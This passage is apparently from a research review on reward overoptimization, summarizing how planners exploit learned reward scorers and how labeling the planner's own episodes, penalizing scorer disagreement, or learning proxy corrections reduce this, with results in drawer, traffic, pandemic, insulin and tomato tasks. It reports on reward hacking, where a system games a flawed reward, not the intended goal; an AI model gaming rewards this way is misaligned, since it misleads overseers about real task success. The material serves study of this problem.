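The most effective remedy was to collect labels on the planner's own behavior. Bakshi and Bose trained a drawer scorer on 250 ordinary comparisons, let the planner search against it, and used the other 250 labels on the resulting episodes. Hard search then achieved a return of 834, compared with 504 when all 500 labels came from the original data, although the drawer stayed shut in 2 of 10 runs. When the planner also lowered its rating of plans on which several scorers disagreed, the return reached 975 and the drawer opened every time. That return matched the result from 2,000 ordinary labels and exceeded the cloned policy's 898.

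Bakshi and Bose prove that, for scorers linear in known features of a plan, the number of labels needed for safe search grows in proportion to how much more the planner's proposals vary than the labeled data. Labeling the planner's own episodes directly reduces that mismatch. Huang and colleagues note that fresh feedback during training reduces overoptimization in language models but is expensive to collect.

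Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built a method around such labels. It trains a policy on a hand-written proxy and collects labels for whether an episode from that policy is better than one from the reference. A network then learns a correction to the proxy, mostly by lowering the reward for behavior that the proxy overrated, and the process repeats.

In the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato environments, this method outperformed the reference, even though the divergence-based methods had failed with the same references. It still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference was a randomly initialized policy, because the reference served only as a comparison. The preferences came from a simulated labeler that knew the true reward, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with human labelers.

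Training longer on the repaired rewards did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task, training well beyond the point reached during the repair eventually made the policy worse.
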